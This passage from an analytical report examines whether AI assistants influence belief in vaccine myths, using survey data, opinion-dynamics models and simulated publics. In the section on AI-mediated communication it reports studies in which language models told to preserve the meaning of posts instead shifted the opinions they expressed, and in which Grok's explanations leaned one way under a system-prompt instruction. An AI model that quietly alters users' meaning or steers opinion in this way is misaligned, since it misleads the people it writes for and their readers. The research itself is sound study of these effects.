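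If people who doubt vaccines seek out assistants, assistant use could be linked to belief in the myth that vaccines cause autism even while assistants reduce that belief. Suppose 45% of weekly users believed the myth before they began asking AI, and its answers lowered that to 35%. A single poll would still find more belief among users than among non-users if fewer than 35% of non-users believed it.

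Another possibility is that people turn to AI because they have no doctor they trust. KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026) reports that 39% of people without a trusted provider lean towards believing the autism claim, compared with 24% of those who have one. This 15-point gap is the same size as the gap between weekly AI users and people who never use AI for health. Lacking a trusted provider could therefore explain the whole link only if every weekly user lacked one and every non-user had one. That is impossible, because 20% of adults are weekly users and only 16% lack a trusted provider. If 30% of weekly users and 10% of non-users lacked one, this would account for about 3 of the 15 points, assuming that lacking a provider makes the same difference to belief in both groups.

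Social media use could explain more of the link with AI. According to Pasquini and colleagues, 61% of people who get health information from chatbots at least sometimes also get it from social media, compared with 36% of all adults. If both figures count at least occasional use, that implies about 29% among people who rarely or never use chatbots for health. KFF found that 37% of weekly users of social media for health leaned towards believing the autism claim, compared with 16% of those who never use it for health. Multiplying the 32-point difference in social media use by the 21-point difference in belief gives about 7 points, nearly half of the link with AI. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys and compares the heaviest users of social media for health with people who never use it for health. But it is large enough to matter, and KFF does not list social media use among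 its controls either.

The remaining possibility is that assistants mislead people. In the tests described earlier, the leading products firmly rejected the autism claim, even when a user said they believed it, so these products are unlikely to explain most of the link for this myth. They may do worse with a persistent user or a question that takes a rumour for granted, and some people use weaker products. People who ask AI most often may also fail to notice a bad answer if they overestimate their judgement. In KFF's May poll, 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true from false in its answers, compared with 51% of other adults.

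National trends do not show whether AI use causes these beliefs. If it caused the whole difference in belief, the growth in use since 2024 would have raised the share of adults who lean towards believing the autism claim by only two or three points. KFF measured 24% in January 2025 and 26% in May 2026, which fits this explanation but could easily be due to chance. Belief that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA fell from 30% in April 2025 to 24%, even though frequent AI users are more likely to believe it. If assistants were spreading that myth, something else must have outweighed their influence.

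Doubt and social media probably explain more of the link than misleading answers do, but nobody has the data to confirm it. Researchers face the same difficulty with other media. Progressive Charlestown (2026) quotes a study of MMR hesitancy that leaves open whether hesitant adults seek out unreliable sources, such sources target them, or other people are better at ignoring bad information.

As a first step, KFF could use its existing data to check how much of the link between AI use and doubt remains after accounting for social media use, parenthood and having a trusted doctor. To find out which came first, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they started asking AI about health until well afterwards.

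| Explanation | Belief in the myth before people start using AI for health | Change after they start |
|---|---|---|
| Doubters seek out assistants | Already higher | None, or a fall |
| People without a trusted doctor turn to AI | Already higher, mainly among those without a doctor | None, or a fall |
| AI users also use social media | Already higher, mainly among heavy social media users | A rise only if social media use also rises |
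| Assistants mislead people | No higher than among other people | A rise |

Following people over time would still leave some doubt, because whatever led someone to start using AI, such as a new baby, might also change their views on vaccines. A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Researchers could encourage a random half of a large group of parents to ask an AI assistant of their choice their next vaccine question, then compare the two halves' beliefs some months later. With the parents' permission, they could also read the conversations to see how the assistants answered. Some parents would ignore the encouragement, and their reasons would help show whether they objected to the assistant's position on vaccines or to AI itself.

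## What changes when assistants learn from the public and people talk to each other

An assistant's answers about vaccines may influence people who never ask it, because they talk to friends and relatives who do. The public also writes much of the text that assistants learn from, so a change in public opinion could eventually change assistants' answers. The influencer model leaves out both effects, because its ordinary people never talk to each other and its sources keep fixed positions.

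### An assistant that reports the average opinion

The simplest assistant that learns from the public just reports everyone's average opinion. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, added one, called an oracle, to the model in which people average the opinions of everyone close enough to their own. The rule for each person is:

next opinion = βO + (1 − β)[ατ + (1 − α)N]

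Here O is the oracle's answer and β is the weight the person gives it. The true value is τ, and α is the weight the person gives to direct evidence of it. N is the average opinion of everyone within the person's threshold, including the person. The oracle has no evidence of its own.

Rodrigo simulated 500 people whose opinions started at random points between 0 and 1, and set the true value at 0.8. When nobody had direct evidence and everyone gave the oracle some weight, all opinions converged on about 0.5, the starting average. This happened even when that weight was 0.01, the smallest tested.

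An example with three people on the vaccination scale shows why. Their views are too far apart for them to listen to each other, they have no direct evidence, and each gives the oracle a weight of 0.2.

| Round | Sceptic | Mild supporter | Firm supporter | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.70 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −0.23 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
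| 10 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

In every round, each person moves a fifth of the way to the same point, so the gap between any two of them shrinks by a fifth. With a weight of 0.01, the gaps would shrink by 1% a round and halve after 69 rounds, so a smaller weight only delays agreement. The calculation doesn't include the safety of vaccines, so three people with an average of −0.5 would also have agreed on −0.5.

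The result changes if people listen to the oracle only when its answer is within their threshold. People far from the average then never listen to it, and separate clusters usually persist. In a few of Rodrigo's runs, a low weight and a wide threshold still produced full agreement, apparently because people moved slowly enough to bring others with them.

When everyone also had some direct evidence, all opinions eventually reached the true value of 0.8. Rodrigo had expected the oracle to speed this up, but it could slow it down if people relied heavily on the oracle and gave the evidence little weight. With weights of 0.32 for the oracle and 0.01 for the evidence, people quickly gathered near the average and then moved slowly towards the truth. Once people agree, the oracle's average matches what they already think, so relying on it reduces the influence of the evidence. By our calculation,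 their distance from the truth then halves every 102 rounds, compared with every 69 without the oracle. It shrinks even more slowly if the oracle's average is out of date.

The oracle helped when only a few people had evidence. Without it, informed people who put a lot of trust in their evidence moved to the truth so fast that they lost contact with everyone else. With it, all 500 people could reach 0.8 even when only 5% had evidence, if they gave the oracle enough weight. People's final accuracy was about the same whether the oracle averaged everyone's opinions or only those of the informed.

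### Between an oracle and a fixed source

Today's leading assistants reject the claim that vaccines cause autism, which about a quarter of Americans lean towards believing, so they don't simply report the average view. A realistic assistant is somewhere between an oracle and a source fixed at +1.

The linear model used earlier for mirroring can represent this mixture if the assistant's answer lies a fraction w of the way from +1 to the public's average opinion. The average then settles at c(1 − w)/(a + c(1 − w)), where a is the pull of moderation (0.1) and c is the pull of the answer (0.3). It falls from 0.75 when w is 0 to 0.60 when w is 0.5 and 0.23 when w is 0.9. The spread stays at 0.5 for every w because everyone still gets the same answer. Mirroring each user halfway gave the same average of 0.60 but a wider spread of 0.63, meaning people agreed less.

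In the full influencer model, an assistant that reports the average can strengthen whichever camp is already larger. We gave the assistant a strength of 0.5 and a width of 1, then looked for the position where its answer equals the resulting average opinion.

| Case | Share below 0 | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default sources, no assistant | 16% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Default sources, averaging assistant | about 2.5% | 0.83 | 0.38 |
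| Hostile government, no assistant | 70% | −0.39 | 0.86 |
| Hostile government, averaging assistant | about 94% | −0.81 | 0.44 |

With the default sources, the averaging assistant has almost as much effect as one fixed at +1. It starts near the larger camp and draws more people into it, which raises the average and therefore the assistant's answer. In a country where a hostile government has already turned most people against vaccines, the assistant instead draws more people into the anti-vaccine camp, and its answer falls with the average. An assistant fixed at +1 would have cut the share of people below zero there to just under a quarter. Views become more alike in both countries, but they move towards the medical evidence only in the first.

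With a stronger assistant, where public opinion ends up could depend on where it starts. With the default sources and an assistant strength of 1.5, 50% stronger than the experts, we found that the assistant's answer and average public opinion can settle near either +0.9 or −0.9, depending on the public's starting opinion.

### Feedback and lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "lock-in" for a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persists. Its mathematical model has one assistant and many people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. The people keep taking their own imperfect measurements, report their beliefs to the assistant, and revise those beliefs based on its answer.

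The trouble comes from counting evidence twice. Suppose a father mentions a worry about a vaccine ingredient, the assistant learns from it and from similar worries, and its next answer is slightly more cautious. If he treats that answer as independent confirmation, he becomes more confident in his worry because of his own earlier remark. The assistant then learns from his new confidence, and the cycle repeats.

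The outcome depends on the product of the number of people, the weight the assistant gives each person's belief, and the weight each person gives the assistant's belief. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the true value, but if it is more than 1, nobody does, however many measurements they take. With 100 people, lock-in occurs if both weights are above 0.1. A country of millions won't necessarily reach lock-in, because people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, as Qiu and colleagues point out.

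The proof also requires that everyone keep treating the assistant's answer as independent and that the assistant learn only from its users. A company that gave more weight to new safety data than to users' opinions would weaken the loop. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and abilities that models gain without human data also work against lock-in, but they do not settle how the opposing forces balance.

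The researchers looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, on the main measure, began to fall faster or stopped rising after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of opinions, since two people can disagree about the same concept.

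*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback when no new evidence arrives after the start. Each person begins with one piece of information, then repeatedly averages the opinions of friends with the output of an AI. The AI's output is a mixture of its previous output and a weighted average of current opinions. With or without the AI, everyone ends up with the same opinion, so the AI has no effect on the final spread. It does affect how close that shared opinion comes to the average of all the original information.

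Their main result concerns a majority and a minority, each of which talks mostly within itself. If the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, some mixes of training data improve the final opinion in every situation considered, but if it updates faster, essentially none do. Fast updating feeds the majority's overrepresented opinions back to the public before the minority's information has time to spread.

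The theorem covers every possible level of reliance on the AI in each group, and a range of segregation, measured as how many times as likely people are to have a link within their group as across groups. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the lower end of that range must be above 4 and the upper end above 40. Acemoglu and colleagues chose these bounds to simplify the proof and do not consider them necessary. A fast-updating AI can still help in a particular society, but its designers cannot choose one mix of training data that is sure to help in all of them. Harm is certain in a narrower case, where both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority has too much weight in the training data, which means more than 80% for a majority twice the minority's size.

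In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, specialised AIs improved the final opinion on every topic when each trained on the group that knew about its topic and that group relied on it most. Replacing them with a single general AI made the final opinion worse on at least one topic. This seems to conflict with Rodrigo's finding that it hardly matters whom the oracle averages, but evidence arrives differently in the two models. Rodrigo's informed people receive evidence in every round, whereas in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues the final opinion depends on how the original information is weighted. Vaccination is closer to Rodrigo's case, because researchers continue to publish safety data, although not everyone pays attention to them.

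Variety also helped in experiments on language models without people. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel, 2025) reports an experiment that divided a fixed set of training data among different numbers of models and retrained them on their own output ten times. More diverse groups of models kept their performance better, while relying on a single model sped up the decline. This is an argument for having several assistants answer questions about vaccination, even if they all take the experts' position, because one assistant's errors would be less likely to spread to everyone.

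### What simulated publics can show

Testing these theories on real populations would take years, so researchers often use language models to simulate people. Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano hold opinions on four contested topics and repeatedly consult an authority, another copy that summarised the group's views. After 200 rounds, the opinions had clustered at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

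However, simulated people can lose their differences without outside influence. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) used one of three small language models at a time to simulate 25 people with different jobs and opinions. In some runs, the simulated people discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections with each other for ten rounds. In matching runs, each saw only its own writing.

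Groups ended with less variance than the matching isolated agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. But the isolated agents also lost 44% of their variance on average, nearly all of it the first time they rewrote their own arguments. We calculated from the averages Fadel and colleagues report that this loss accounts for more than half of the groups' total loss. The groups also did not settle on compromises, and in 53 runs every agent that still had a view ended on the same side.

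Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, traced where such a consensus comes from. They stored 20 agents' opinions on an invented policy question as numbers outside the language model. The model turned each agent's number into a comment and converted other agents' comments back into numbers. The opinions averaged 0.50 at the start, so easily persuaded agents should have agreed on about 0.50.

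| Language model | Where the agents agreed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 |

All four groups agreed almost completely, but two settled on an opinion far from their starting average. The models expressed or read opinions with a slight slant, which built up as comments went round the group. When Akbar and colleagues made some agents stubborn, disagreement lasted, as classical theory predicts.

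Simulated publics are useful for checking whether a theory works as its equations predict, and for finding faults in groups of AI agents. They are weak evidence about real people, and both teams warn against treating their results as such evidence. If one assistant makes views on vaccines more alike in a simulation, that may be only because the same language model played every simulated person.

### AI inside human conversation

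An assistant can influence people who never consult it if their friends use it to write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues had nine language models draft or polish social media posts on 13 contested topics, not including vaccination. Although instructed to preserve the original meaning, the models tended to shift the opinion expressed, usually in the same direction on a given topic. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

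Tsirtsis and colleagues studied what such edits could do across a network by adapting the model in which people average others' opinions but stay partly attached to their own first one. Readers see a friend's opinion x as the edited version mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and a smaller m means heavier editing. This has the same effect as giving everybody an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion is always ν.

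Repeated exchanges can amplify the edits. If everyone has the same attachment λ to their first opinion, and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually shifts by

(1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

times the average change that a single round of editing makes. With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.9, the factor is about 1.9. In simulations on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, 60% of whom used the AI, it reached 8.9. A large factor need not mean a large shift, since the average change from one round of editing may be tiny.

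Tsirtsis and colleagues report the average opinion but not the spread, which can also be calculated from their equation. If two equal camps start at −0.8 and 0.8 and read only their own side's posts, and the AI has ν at +1, then with the same values of λ and m the camps move to about −0.46 and 0.84. The gap between them falls from 1.6 to 1.3. A shared writing tool could therefore bring camps closer together even if they never read each other's posts. In a network where everybody reads everybody, the same edits would raise the average without changing the spread.

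A platform can change the direction of this influence with one instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts and applied it to 78 posts about abortion. Grok's comments supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they removed an instruction that included "challenging mainstream narratives". The view that vaccines are safe is also a mainstream narrative, but nobody appears to have run the same test on posts about vaccines.

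Experiments with real people cover shorter periods. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,265 people recruited around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how much they believed a political statement, saw three other responses, and could then change their rating. All three responses came from other participants in the control sessions, while in the other sessions one came from a chatbot that knew whether the statement was true and adapted its argument to the person.

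With the chatbot, ratings moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 without it. Participants also chose whose responses to see next, and 70% of those who had a chatbot followed it at least once. The people they followed were also more accurate, at an average of 1.55 points from the truth compared with 2.02 in the control sessions. Everyone in the chatbot sessions had a chatbot, which may explain part of that difference because there were more accurate people to follow. It also means the experiment cannot show whether accurate beliefs spread to people without one.

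A chatbot can also change how people talk with others afterwards. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, asked 83 people to discuss whether economic growth helps the environment with a GPT-3.5 chatbot. The chatbot always disagreed with them, always agreed, or gave both sides. The participants then discussed the same question by text with a person who was secretly following a script and disagreed with everyone at first.

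| Chatbot | Changed their stated opinion after the chatbot | Later replies that expressed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always disagreed | 59% | 31% |
| Gave both sides | 31% | 39% |
| Always agreed | 33% | 49% |

The chatbot that disagreed with participants changed significantly more opinions than the balanced one, but participants trusted it less. Those whose chatbot had agreed with them were more agreeable towards the person who challenged them. An assistant that agrees with a vaccine sceptic may therefore not change the sceptic's view but still make their next conversation with a doctor friendlier. This inference is speculative because each group had fewer than 30 people and the question had no correct answer.

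### Is a friend's influence only second-hand?

Cicala and colleagues leave out conversation partly for simplicity and partly because, they argue, a friend only passes on a source's influence. The second reason works well when a friend forwards an assistant's answer word for word. The recipient then gets the same message at the same position, so a modeller can simply increase the assistant's strength.

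Most friends give their own opinion instead. To see the effect in the linear model, suppose conversation draws everyone towards the average opinion with a pull of 0.3, the same as the assistant's.

| Case | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Neither assistant nor conversation | 0 | 1.0 |
| Conversation only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Assistant only | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Assistant and conversation | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Assistant twice as strong, no conversation | 0.86 | 0.38 |

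Adding conversation narrows the spread exactly as much as doubling the assistant's strength, but it does not change the average, because a friend who has moved to 0.75 draws others towards 0.75 rather than +1. The assistant halves the spread among people who never talk to each other, but reduces it by only a quarter among people who do. The influencer model therefore probably overstates how much more alike an assistant would make people's views.

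A model without conversation may understate how many people an assistant affects. If only the 59% of adults who ever use AI for health respond to the assistant, the average opinion of the other 41% stays at 0 in the linear model without conversation but rises to 0.43 with it, as long as users and non-users mix freely. In the Montgomery County simulation described earlier, a prominent source also influenced people outside its range through their friends. The effect on non-users would be much smaller if they mostly talked to one another.

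Some of what people learn from those around them does not come from any prominent source. In *Opinion-Driven Vaccination and Epidemic Dynamics on Heterogeneous Networks* (2026), Roy, Shekhar and colleagues simulated 2,000 people whose support for vaccination depended on their contacts' opinions and on how many of those contacts were infected. A stronger response to nearby infection raised support and reduced the disease, while dominant peer influence could increase infection in the long run. Cicala and colleagues' model would have to treat a neighbour's measles as random drift, which is equally likely to push a person either way. But an outbreak pushes many neighbours in the same direction at once, whatever experts, deniers or an assistant tell them.
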